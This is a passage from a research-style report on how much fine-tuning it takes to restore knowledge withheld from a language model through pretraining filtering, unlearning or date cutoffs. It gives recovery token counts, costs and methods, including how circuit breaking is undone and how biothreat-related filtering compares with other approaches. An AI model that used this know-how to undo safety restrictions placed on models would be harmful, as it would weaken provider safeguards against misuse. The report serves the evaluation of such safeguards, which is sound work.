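*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) offers an explanation for the split. In its experiments, an adapter learned as fast as full fine-tuning until it ran out of capacity, and then fell behind. The paper suggests estimating when this happens by comparing the adapter's capacity with the amount of information in the training data. A typical dataset contains about 1 bit of information per token that the model could not have predicted. The adapter needs at most that much capacity, since useful learning doesn't require memorising every word.

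Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, have since measured adapters' capacity directly by training them to memorise random tokens. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning of the same model. Adapters on a model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, stored one and a half times as much as adapters of the same size on its attention layers, and more than four times as much in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

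A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, has about 3 million parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 6 million bits. The handbook contains 130,000 bits, at 1 bit per token. Even if every sentence about procurement held three times as much new information for a restricted model as for an ordinary one, the adapter could store the whole handbook 15 times over. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) supports this on a small scale, with adapters that learned 500 new facts perfectly. Limiting customers to adapter training therefore does very little to stop them from adding the contents of a handbook.

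Tan and colleagues also attached adapters to an untrained model with random weights. Once they let training adjust the overall scale of the model's outputs, these adapters stored slightly more than adapters on a pretrained model. By this measure, leaving a subject out of pretraining does not reduce how much of it an adapter can store, though storing information about a subject is different from learning to use it.

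Reinforcement fine-tuning carries far less information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that a model gains at most about 1 bit from each answer a scoring program marks right or wrong. With 300 prompts, in line with Google Cloud's advice, and 32 answers to each, that comes to under 10,000 bits, a quarter of what the handbook's rules would need by the estimate above. When Tan and colleagues hid two-digit secrets in training data, supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret information, while reinforcement learning stored none because the model rarely guessed the secrets and so got no reward for them.

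### From a handbook to a body of law

A handbook is a small part of institutional knowledge, and models trained on whole fields have used far more data. Yang and colleagues list 30 billion tokens of continued pretraining for SaulLM-7B, a legal model, and 520 billion for its larger successors. The smaller figure is 230,000 times the length of the manufacturer's handbook. Two medical projects used about 15 billion and 47 billion tokens.

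These projects aimed to build good specialists, and nobody has shown that so much text is necessary. They started from general-purpose models, which had probably been trained on a fair amount of law. A restricted model might need more text to reach the same level, or less if the customer only cares about one branch of law in one country. But at 1 bit per token, 30 billion tokens would contain about 20 times as much information as even a rank-256 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B can store. Updating all the weights would therefore be a better way to restore a whole field, as Biderman and colleagues' results on code suggest.

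The closest tests to training on company documents use public texts about the size of a handbook. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, applied EntiGraph to 15 lecture transcripts totalling 124,000 tokens. With up to 32 million synthetic tokens, accuracy on questions about the lectures rose from 48.3% to 53.9%, a smaller gain than on the articles and books.

Lenin, Nicastro and colleagues (2026) work at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but in *EmbGen* they too used public articles. One collection held 20 articles about the United States (159,000 tokens) and another held 20 about European cities (281,000 tokens). They generated questions and answers from each collection and trained adapters on up to 20 million tokens of this material. A judge model counted an answer as correct only if its facts were right and it covered the essential parts of the question. Accuracy rose from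 0.8% to 28.8% on the first collection and from 4.2% to 28.2% on the second. On ten articles with little in common, no method got above 7.2%.

Even these figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Lenin and colleagues tried several versions and reported whichever scored best on the test. The gap between these figures and Tang and colleagues' 91% is large. Tang and colleagues generated far more text for each page of source material and asked about short passages, while many of the EmbGen questions required facts from several places. A manufacturer's questions would often require this too, since a purchase may fall under the approval rules, the supplier policy and an existing contract at once.

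Results were somewhat more encouraging for deployers on a test whose questions require information from several documents. Tang and colleagues trained models on 15 million synthetic tokens made from 609 articles, and accuracy rose from 60.9% to 86.6% for one model and from 73.2% to 88.4% for another.

Retrieval is still hard to beat for looking up facts. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the untrained model scored 60.4% when given relevant extracts from a search system, four points more than the trained model scored without retrieval. Combining training and retrieval raised the score to 62.6%. However, the search was unusually easy, finding the right article more than 99% of the time. Abonizio and colleagues got much weaker results when their system retrieved short extracts instead of whole articles. They also found that retrieval hurt performance on unrelated tests, but they had attached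 a news article to every question, whether or not it was relevant, which a sensible deployer would avoid.

### Reciting a rule and acting on it

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model can answer questions. An assistant that handles purchasing also has to notice that a rule applies when nobody mentions it. If an engineer asks it to order bearings for €30,000 today and another €30,000 of the same bearings tomorrow, it has to recognise that the two orders may count as one and need the treasurer's signature. It may also have to decide which of two conflicting rules takes priority, or apply an exception that isn't in the handbook because everyone is expected to know it.

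The difference between strict and lenient grades in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can recall a fact without using it, even when the fact is a single sentence about a metal. Varied examples nearly closed that gap, but each question required only one new fact. Yang and colleagues give a more demanding example, in which their trained model compared a writer's commentary in two articles, although none of its synthetic training text covered both. They present this as an illustration and did not measure how often it works.

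Training a model to act competently would require different data from a rewritten handbook. The data might include past purchase requests with the decisions staff made, or simulated cases in which the assistant acts and a program checks the outcome. Reinforcement fine-tuning suits this stage better, since the model can practise applying rules it has already learned from text. The studies above give no figure for how many such cases a model would need.

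Hiring a contractor or moving money unnoticed takes skill in using institutional knowledge. The token counts here are therefore better evidence of how much data a model needs to be well informed about an organization than of how much it needs to be effective inside one.

### An estimate for the manufacturer's handbook

The table below works out what it would take to train the 130,000-token handbook into an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each column copies the proportions of one experiment. All three assume that:

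- the model makes two passes over the synthetic text, which repeats the handbook's facts as densely as the handbook does;
- the writing model costs $1 per million tokens of output, including what it reads;
- a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion operations per second in practice;
- training an adapter takes four operations per parameter per token, following Thinking Machines Lab's calculation;
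- the adapter has 2.7 million parameters for each unit of rank and stores 2 bits in each, while the text contains 1 bit per token.

The prices and processor speed are round numbers that a reader can replace.

| | 40 rewrites, as in Abonizio and colleagues | 350 times the source, as in Yang and colleagues | 4,000 times the source, as in Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 5.2 million tokens | 45.5 million tokens | 520 million tokens |
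| Sightings of an average fact | 80 | 700 | 8,000 |
| Adapter rank needed to memorise all the text | 1 | 9 | 96 |
| Cost of writing the text | $5 | $46 | $520 |
| Training time on one processor | 14 minutes | 2 hours | 23 hours |
| Cost of training | Under $1 | $6 | $69 |

Writing the text costs several times as much as training on it. If the writing model were 50 times as expensive, the total in the middle column would be about $2,300 and the total in the right-hand column about $26,000. A target model with 70 billion parameters would raise the training cost about ninefold, to about $600 in the most expensive case. The manufacturer would probably spend more on the staff who prepare the documents and test the result.

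For that money, the training in the middle column might bring an improvement like the 6 points on lecture transcripts or the 17 on articles and books. The training in the right-hand column might bring closer to the 60 points on Wikipedia passages, if most of the questions are simple look-ups. The experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may need to be shown each fact fewer times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters learn facts considerably more effectively than models with 1 billion.

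The estimate could also be too low. All the models in these experiments had ordinary pretraining, so they already had some idea of what a signature or a supplier is for. The handbook doesn't explain these things, so an assistant whose pretraining data had the whole subject filtered out would have to learn them from other data.

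## Is a model that never saw a subject harder to teach it?

Filtering a subject out of a model's pretraining data makes the model harder to teach that subject later. In experiments with medicine and biology, filtered models needed more fine-tuning to catch up with unfiltered ones than did models that had learned the subject and then gone through unlearning. But the amount needed was still small. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one run in the best-known test cost about $50. In another study, the 1-billion-parameter model that was hardest to retrain caught up after 2.09 million tokens, about 16 times the length of the manufacturer's handbook.

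Published recovery costs range from 100,000 tokens to 300 million. Most of that range comes from what the researchers counted as catching up.

### Three hundred million tokens of biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues ran the best-known test. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each and filtered the data for all but one. Their strictest filter looked for 6,178 scientific terms that a language model had collected from papers related to biological threats. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept about half of those in the training data.

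O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a multiple-choice test from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which covers knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Guessing gives 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. They therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%. In a harder version, where a model has to rate each answer without seeing the others, the scores were 36.3% and 24.4%. The filtered model lost less than two points on a test of general knowledge.

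They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the missing subject, for a total of 305 million tokens. They did this four times, twice updating all the weights and twice training an adapter. They report that the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same result to mean that recovering the knowledge takes up to 305 million tokens. Training stopped at that point, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

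O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This restored none of the withheld knowledge in the filtered models, but it did restore it in models that had only gone through circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden text. A deployer could therefore undo circuit breaking without any documents on the subject.

The result has two weaknesses as a guide to other models. Fine-tuning had to close a gap of only 8 to 12 percentage points, because the unfiltered model also scored low on the subject. And none of the models resisted fine-tuning combined with a relevant passage in the prompt. A company would combine the two if it trained an assistant on its handbook and also attached pages from it to the prompt.

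### Filtering compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford compared filtering and unlearning on medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and used a classifier to find the medical content. They tried two kinds of token filtering, one that left the medical words readable and one that replaced them with a placeholder, and also tried dropping whole pages.

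Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with placeholders. This means an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with 1/7,000 of the compute. The figure measures the model's lack of medical knowledge before any fine-tuning. Document filtering gave only about a 30-fold slowdown.

To get a feel for the larger number, take the usual rule that a model with N parameters should train on about 20N tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

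C ≈ 6 · N · 20N = 120N²

Cutting compute (C) by a factor of 7,000 cuts the parameter count (N) by a factor of √7,000, or about 84. The matching unfiltered model would have about 21 million parameters, fewer than any model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending a trend line. Still, the filtered model did answer health questions poorly, in one case describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

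The 7,000-fold figure does not measure how much training such a model needs to learn medicine. Rathi and Radford measured that by fine-tuning each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on other PubMed papers matched the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned one. The model that was shown medical words but not trained to predict them needed three times as many, and the one with document filtering needed one and a half times as many. A provider that drops whole documents may therefore gain little over unlearning, unless its filter is very thorough.

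The unlearned model at first appeared to know the least, with a far higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss fell almost at once when fine-tuning began. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different unlearning method, which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when it reads forbidden text. Fine-tuning an 800-million-parameter model on about half a million tokens reversed most of the effect.

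### Training against a subject during pretraining

A filtered model gets no instruction about the missing subject, and what it does there depends on whatever it picked up from the remaining text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make the subject actively harder to learn. They first removed the most medical fifth of their training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on the most medical part of the discarded text, in the opposite direction:

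θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_F(θ)

L_F is the loss on the discarded medical documents, and c sets the strength of the step. Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it makes the text less probable. Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression, and it adds about 2% to the compute used in pretraining.

They trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters and used the same PubMed test as Rathi and Radford. The table gives results for the largest size. The researchers wanted the models to retain biology, so the last column shows how much each method increased the loss on correct answers to biology questions.

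| Method | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model | Share of pretraining tokens | Added loss on biology answers, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.001% | 1.01 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.010% | 0.59 |

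Recovering the knowledge took twenty times as many tokens after suppression as after document filtering, and suppression did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than token filtering or unlearning. But every model caught up, and Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts of training small, noting that even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. They trained each model only once, so some of the difference between methods could be luck.

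Token filtering does less well here than in the earlier study, where it was almost nine times as hard to reverse as document filtering. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi used a much stricter document filter, which caught 99% of the medical documents but removed even more documents that weren't medical.

Performance before fine-tuning is again a poor predictor of how long a restriction will last. The unlearned model's initial loss on PubMed text was 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, while the loss of the model with document filtering alone was only 0.21 above. Yet the unlearned model needed only 50% more tokens than the document-filtered model to catch up with the unfiltered one. A provider that finds a restricted model hopeless at procurement on the day of release has therefore learned almost nothing about how well the restriction will survive training.

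### Why 0.1 million and 300 million tokens can both be right

The smallest training set in the table, at 100,000 tokens, is shorter than the manufacturer's handbook. It amounts to about 50 passages of 2,048 tokens each, which is too few to cover medicine, so the filtered model must have caught up in some other way.

Much of what the filtered model learned was probably style. PubMed papers have their own phrasing, abbreviations and ways of reporting statistics. The unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, which seldom read like that, so it was not very good at predicting PubMed text either. A filtered model could therefore match its predictions by learning the style of medical papers.

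Suppose a share s of the tokens in a paper can be predicted only by someone who knows the medical facts, and the rest depend on grammar and style. The average loss is then

L = s · L_facts + (1 − s) · L_style

Document filtering left the largest model 0.21 behind on this average. If s is, for illustration, one tenth, the model can close the gap by improving by about 0.23 (0.21 ÷ 0.9) on the other nine tenths, without learning any medical facts. A smaller or larger share would not change the argument much.

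Data from Glarou and Jaggi support this explanation. They fine-tuned models with 521 million parameters until each one's PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's, then tested them on medical questions. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's. Afterward it was slightly worse, at 1.54 above, even though both models now predicted PubMed text equally well. A difference of 1.54 means that the filtered model gave each token of a correct answer a probability about 4.7 times lower, on average, than the unfiltered model did (e^1.54 ≈ 4.7).

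After a little fine-tuning, the unlearned model went from 5.35 above to 1.63 above, close to where document filtering alone had ended up. It was a filtered model with unlearning applied on top, and the fine-tuning had removed the unlearning but left the effect of the filter. The suppressed model was still 2.32 above after ten times as much training.

O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether their models could pick out particular facts about biology, and the unfiltered model they were trying to match had trained on about 27 times as much text as the largest model in Glarou and Jaggi's study. It isn't surprising that this took far more fine-tuning. But style could affect scores on their test too. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology in the hope of reducing their knowledge further, the scores often went up. They suspect that text resembling biology helped the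 models exploit clues in the questions.

Of the two measures, the test questions are the better guide because a customer cares about the answers. The manufacturer wants to know whether an order for €60,000 will reach the treasurer, not how well the assistant predicts the next word of a contract. As with the handbook experiments, even a test score measures that only indirectly.

But a customer also doesn't need the assistant to relearn the whole subject, which is what recovery cost measures. To match an unrestricted model on all of company law, the assistant would have to learn about mergers, insolvency and the rights of minority shareholders. The manufacturer needs it to learn only the firm's own approval rules and enough background to apply them. That would take far less training than recovering the subject, so a provider should not treat a recovery cost of 300 million tokens as an amount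 of training it can safely allow.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained on the original text of scientific papers, in two passes. A manufacturer would probably teach a model more per page if it had its handbook rewritten in many forms, as Yang, Tang and their colleagues did with their texts.

### The same training for both models

The most useful comparison for a deployer would be between a restricted and an unrestricted model after the same further training. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as other language models learn from words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the pretraining data of a 3-billion-parameter model. They then trained this model and an unfiltered one on the same laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, including viral ones.

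The score was the correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of the mutations, where 1 is perfect. On viral proteins that neither model had trained on, the filtered model scored 0.063 lower than the other model. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on the missing viral sequences and then gave it the same measurements, the difference shrank to 0.001.

If this holds for language, the manufacturer would gain less from training a restricted assistant on its support tickets than from training an ordinary one, until somebody taught the restricted assistant the background. That would offer some protection, but it would also give the manufacturer a reason to pay for general training in business law, which is cheap to do with public textbooks.

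Training the filtered model only on measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter would have allowed, raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before that training. Wikipedia articles restored nothing in O'Brien and colleagues' models, but permitted data closer to the missing subject may restore a good deal.

### Does a larger model cost more to retrain?

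A model that never saw a subject costs more money to teach. Studies disagree on whether it also costs more as a share of what the developer spent on pretraining, mostly because of how they chose the amount of pretraining data.

With document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model needed 0.13 million PubMed tokens to catch up, and their largest needed 0.10 million. The largest model has nine times as many parameters, so training on each token takes about nine times as much compute, and catching up took about seven times as much compute in total. But the largest model was also pretrained on nine times as much text. As a share of pretraining tokens, it needed about 12 times less data to catch up.

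Suppression scaled better. The number of tokens needed to recover the knowledge rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million as models grew, even though the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model. Pretraining grew faster, however, so the tokens needed fell from 0.017% to 0.010% of the pretraining total. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, and that this share fell fastest for unlearning.

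Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse in models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Recovery took a larger share of pretraining tokens as model size increased. The computing needed also rose, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) at 150 million parameters to 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion.

At 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79. Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but filtering had also left them further behind. The share of pretraining rose because every model had trained on the same 315 billion tokens. In the two medical studies, the pretraining text grew in step with the model, so the same recovery is a smaller share of pretraining.

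Roland and colleagues instead kept the fine-tuning fixed and varied the size of the model. They filtered cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, but not virology, out of the training data of models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on the same set of about half a million tokens on a missing subject. This closed less of the gap in larger models. They suggest that most of what a small model gains from text on any subject is general knowledge of language, which a filtered model can get from other text, while a large model gains more that is specific to the subject.

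None of these models is close to the size of a leading commercial one. Suppose a restricted model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If recovery took 0.010% of the training tokens, as it did with suppression, it would need 1.5 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, and with the processor speed and price used for the handbook, the computing would cost about $1,300. This estimate is far outside the range anyone has tested, and it uses matching text loss, an easy measure of recovery. The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few samples that slip through a filter.

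### From medicine to institutions

No published study has filtered institutional knowledge out of a model's pretraining data and then tried to train it back in. Models trained only on text from before a certain date lack knowledge of later institutions, but they also lack knowledge of everything else that came later. The case for withholding institutional knowledge therefore rests on studies of medicine, viruses and a few technical subjects. Institutional knowledge is likely to be harder to withhold than these, for several reasons.

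The medical studies left text about medical institutions in their training data. Glarou and Jaggi, who took their target from Rathi and Radford, told their classifier not to count healthcare policy or administration as medical. A model that had never learned what a bone cyst is could still have read about how hospitals buy equipment.

Labelling the text would also be hard. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used contains terms such as "phlebovirus" and "hemadsorption", which rarely appear in texts about anything else, whereas contract law uses common words like "party", "consideration" and "notice". A classifier that reads the context can tell some of these uses apart, as it has to for "virus" in medicine and in computing, but it also needs a definition of the subject. For example, a news report on a delayed bridge might mention in passing how the city awarded the contract, and it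 isn't obvious whether that makes the report about institutions.

Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. When Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabelled, the filtered model did as well on the withheld subjects as an unfiltered one that had completed 85% of its training. A method that confines each subject to a removable module lowered that figure to 60%. A provider can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but that loses more text. Glarou and Jaggi had to discard a fifth of their text to remove nearly all the material on medicine, and the fraction could be much larger for a subject as widespread as institutions.

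Removing a subject can also damage knowledge the provider wants to keep. *The WMDP Benchmark* provides the closest evidence. It tested unlearning on economics, law and physics in a model with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning removed physics fairly cleanly and hardly changed mathematics scores, but unlearning economics and law significantly harmed econometrics and jurisprudence, the related subjects it was meant to preserve. The loss of jurisprudence may matter less, since a provider removing law might want it gone too. The evidence is also indirect, because unlearning is less precise than filtering and nobody fine-tuned the models afterwards. Suppression could cause similar damage, since it trains the model against every document the classifier flags by mistake.

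O'Brien and colleagues hope that withheld knowledge will be hard to teach back, partly because good training data is hard to find. They note that the datasets and questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. This obstacle mostly disappears for institutional knowledge, because statutes, court decisions, company accounts and business textbooks are easy to find, and the deployer already owns the documents that matter most to it.

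A general sense of how organizations behave may be the hardest thing to keep out of a model. Toxicity is also a broad tendency, and when O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The medical and biological results should apply best to precise facts such as tax rates.

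On balance, a filter for institutional knowledge will probably leak more than a filter for medicine, so recovering the knowledge will probably take less training. The subject's breadth makes recovery harder because there is more to relearn, but this protects the provider only against customers who want all of it.

Researchers could settle much of this by training two models, one of them on data that excludes company law and procurement, then fine-tuning both on the handbook of an invented company and comparing their purchasing decisions. The experiment need not be expensive. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a $476,000 contract, and Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest model on five processors.

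## Can ordinary fine-tuning bring withheld knowledge back by accident?

A company that fine-tunes a restricted model for one purpose can accidentally teach it something else. Suppose the manufacturer trains its engineering assistant on support tickets to improve its repair advice. The tickets also mention late invoices, service contracts and the manager who approves overtime. Nobody has measured how much of this a restricted model would retain. The closest evidence comes from language models trained only on text from before a certain date, which researchers then had to turn into assistants without teaching them about later years.

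In tests, these models recall almost nothing from after their cutoff dates. But most of their developers were unusually careful with the fine-tuning data, and the tests cover famous events, so they would miss most of what a model learns from a support ticket.

### Why researchers build models that stop at a date

The quickest way for economists to find out whether language models can forecast is to test them on past events, but an ordinary model's training data already includes the outcomes. If the model predicts the 2008 crash from 2007 news, it may be recalling the crash rather than forecasting it, a problem economists call lookahead bias. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) lists examples from earlier research, including models that picked election winners from biographies and models that recalled old economic figures even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

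Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and asked them whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's share price. They compared models whose training text ended before each headline with models trained on later text. Each standard deviation increase in the part of the later models' judgement that came from hindsight went with about 0.26 percentage points more next-day return. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, ran a similar test on models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and found only a modest advantage from hindsight. Economists also use such models to check other results. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) repeats its analysis with a model whose training text ends in December 1999, before its news sample begins.

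Historians have a different reason for withholding knowledge. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes hopes for research assistants whose knowledge matches the period under study. One candidate is talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) also want to see whether it can predict later events, or learn to program without having read about digital computers. Another model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1914 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*).

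These models are trained on a good deal of text about institutions. TypewriterLM's includes parliamentary debates and London criminal trials, and talkie's includes case law. The models are supposed to lack only the laws, agencies and companies that came after that text. If one of those appears in an answer, the knowledge probably got into the model by accident.

### How modern knowledge gets into the fine-tuning data

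After pretraining, a model mostly continues the text it receives. To make it answer requests, developers fine-tune it on thousands of requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. People living today, or current AI models, wrote the usual datasets.

Fine-tuning data can still carry modern knowledge after every answer that mentions a modern event has been deleted. For example, an answer about a sick child might advise the parents to check what their health plan covers. That advice contains no date or event, but it only makes sense within a modern system of paying for medicine. Luo and colleagues argue that leakage persists in the language itself, even when a modern model imitates old prose. Levine and colleagues add that ready-made data would teach talkie a modern idea of how a chat assistant should behave.

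### Building answers from old words

Luo and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the vocabulary of the answers, a method they call lexical grounding. Each answer y comes from a historical passage p, and every word in it has to satisfy

word ∈ V(p) ∪ A

where V(p) is the set of words in the passage and A is a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". Numbers also have to appear in the passage.

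Suppose the passage is "The treasurer shall sign every order above fifty pounds." The answer "The treasurer shall sign it" passes. "The finance department must approve large purchases" fails, because the passage doesn't contain "finance", "department", "approve", "large" or "purchases". The full procedure has four steps:

1. Luo and colleagues build candidate answers from passages published before the cutoff.
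2. A program checks every word and discards any answer that breaks the rule. It allows for different word endings and for errors in scanned text.
3. Claude Opus, a current model from Anthropic, writes a question to fit each answer, and human reviewers look for modern knowledge. This produced 1,000 pairs.
4. Luo and colleagues fine-tune a copy of TypewriterLM on those pairs to write questions for given answers. It then writes questions for many more answers, and another language model removes incoherent pairs, leaving 287,860.

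The rule doesn't apply to the questions, so the first set depends on the reviewers. Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by applying a similar rule to both questions and answers, using web pages from each model's own period.

The models remained useful despite the restriction. A version of TypewriterLM fine-tuned on only 1,030 examples won 46.5% of its comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model whose developer had used unrestricted answers from modern AI.

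### Screening the data by date

He and colleagues started with ready-made modern data and tried to remove whatever gave away its age. Their aim was to meet a condition from earlier work in economics, which requires the text used to test a model to be statistically independent of the text used to train it. Let tᵣ be 1 if document r was in the training data and 0 if not, and let Dᵣ be 1 if r is in the test set. The condition is

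Pr(tᵣ = 1 | Dᵣ = 1) = Pr(tᵣ = 1) for every r

In words, learning that a document belongs to the test set should not change the chance that the model trained on it. If it does, the measured loss differs from the loss on unseen text by a leakage term:

E[measured loss] = E[true loss] − E[Dᵣ · (Pr(tᵣ = 1 | Dᵣ = 1) / Pr(tᵣ = 1) − 1) · loss]

When test documents are more likely than others to have been in training, the bracketed term is positive and the model looks better than it is. A document counts as training data if it appeared in either pretraining or instruction tuning, so both stages must meet the condition.

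For pretraining, He and colleagues could discard every document published after the cutoff. They couldn't do this with the instruction data, because people and AI models had written all of it long after 1999. Instead, they used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each example could have been written before 2000. It checked for companies, products, events and terms that appeared later, and for subjects that only became important later. They told GPT-4.1 to reject doubtful cases, and kept only the examples it accepted with the highest confidence score. They also removed computer code. About 425,000 examples remained.

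They then had models with different cutoffs complete sentences about six US presidential elections and six major events, such as the outbreak of SARS. When the election or event came before a model's cutoff, the models got 67 of 83 answers right on presidents and 76 of 80 on events. They got none right when it came after. He and colleagues admit that the screen isn't flawless, and a dozen famous facts are a small sample of what could have slipped through.

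*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) used a similar but much looser screen. The screen removed only facts that could go out of date, and it kept 95% of the examples in two programming datasets. Its instructions class "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as timeless because it will always be true. But React 18, a version of a tool for building websites, came out in 2022, and the earliest cutoff among the paper's models is 2013.

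The same screen rejects laws tied to a particular time but accepts generic advice and best practice. If the provider of a restricted model copied this screen, advice on how to get a budget approved would pass.

### How much the models recall

Luo and colleagues ran the largest test of leakage. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries and removed those whose descriptions gave a year. They kept the 1,744 that a current Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly, then asked each historical model what each event was and when it happened.

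Gemini graded the answers twice. The strict criterion required the right year and some correct information beyond the description in the question. The relaxed criterion required only the extra information. The table shows the percentage of events that each model recalled.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
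| talkie, before instruction tuning | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, after | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, before | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, after (287,860 pairs) | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, after (1,030 examples) | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900, after | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

No model recalled more than 0.1% of later events by the strict criterion or 0.9% by the relaxed one. These figures are limited evidence that the models lacked later knowledge, because the models also failed to recall most events from their own training period. A model that can explain only a fifth of those events would probably miss most of any later events it had learned about.

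A rough correction is to divide the second rate by the first. For talkie after tuning, dividing 0.9 by 53.3 gives an estimate that about 1.7% of later events had leaked into the weights. For the larger TypewriterLM dataset, the estimate is 3.0%. The true share could be higher, because this method assumes that a model recalls a leaked event as easily as one it read about many times. It could also be lower, because some of the answers that passed the relaxed criterion may have been lucky guesses.

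TypewriterLM's 0.1% is one event out of 1,168. It was probably the founding of the International Labour Organization, which the model correctly dated to 1919 and linked to a conference in Washington. Luo and colleagues have not found the source of this knowledge. One fact proves little, but it concerns an institution, which is the kind of knowledge a restricted model should lack.

### What instruction tuning did to talkie

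The developers of talkie used modern AI for much of its fine-tuning. They first trained it on examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Next, talkie wrote answers to new prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them, and training made the preferred answers more likely. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations it had with Claude Opus 4.6. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, warns that using modern AI in fine-tuning could introduce modern knowledge. He notes that Mr. Chatterbox, another historical model, also relied on modern AI.

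Recall of events before 1931 rose twelvefold by the strict criterion and sixfold by the relaxed one. Recall of later events only tripled by the relaxed criterion, from about three events to nine. If Claude had taught talkie many facts about later history, recall of later events should have risen at least as fast as recall of earlier ones. More likely, tuning taught talkie to answer questions using what it had already learned in pretraining, including from the few modern documents accidentally included in the data.

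Luo and colleagues also measured how improbable descriptions of events were to each model, in bits per byte of text. For talkie, later events took 1.41 times as many bits per byte as earlier ones before tuning and 1.42 times as many afterwards, so later history had not become more familiar.

GPT-1900 comes closest to a test without precautions, because its developer didn't limit the vocabulary of the modern answers. It still recalled no later events by the strict criterion. This is some evidence that general instruction data doesn't bring back many dated facts, at least in a model with 3 billion parameters.

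Fine-tuning seems to introduce modern style more easily than it restores withheld knowledge. A smaller version of talkie came out of training "speaking in listicles", and Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Claude had this effect just by preferring some answers over others.

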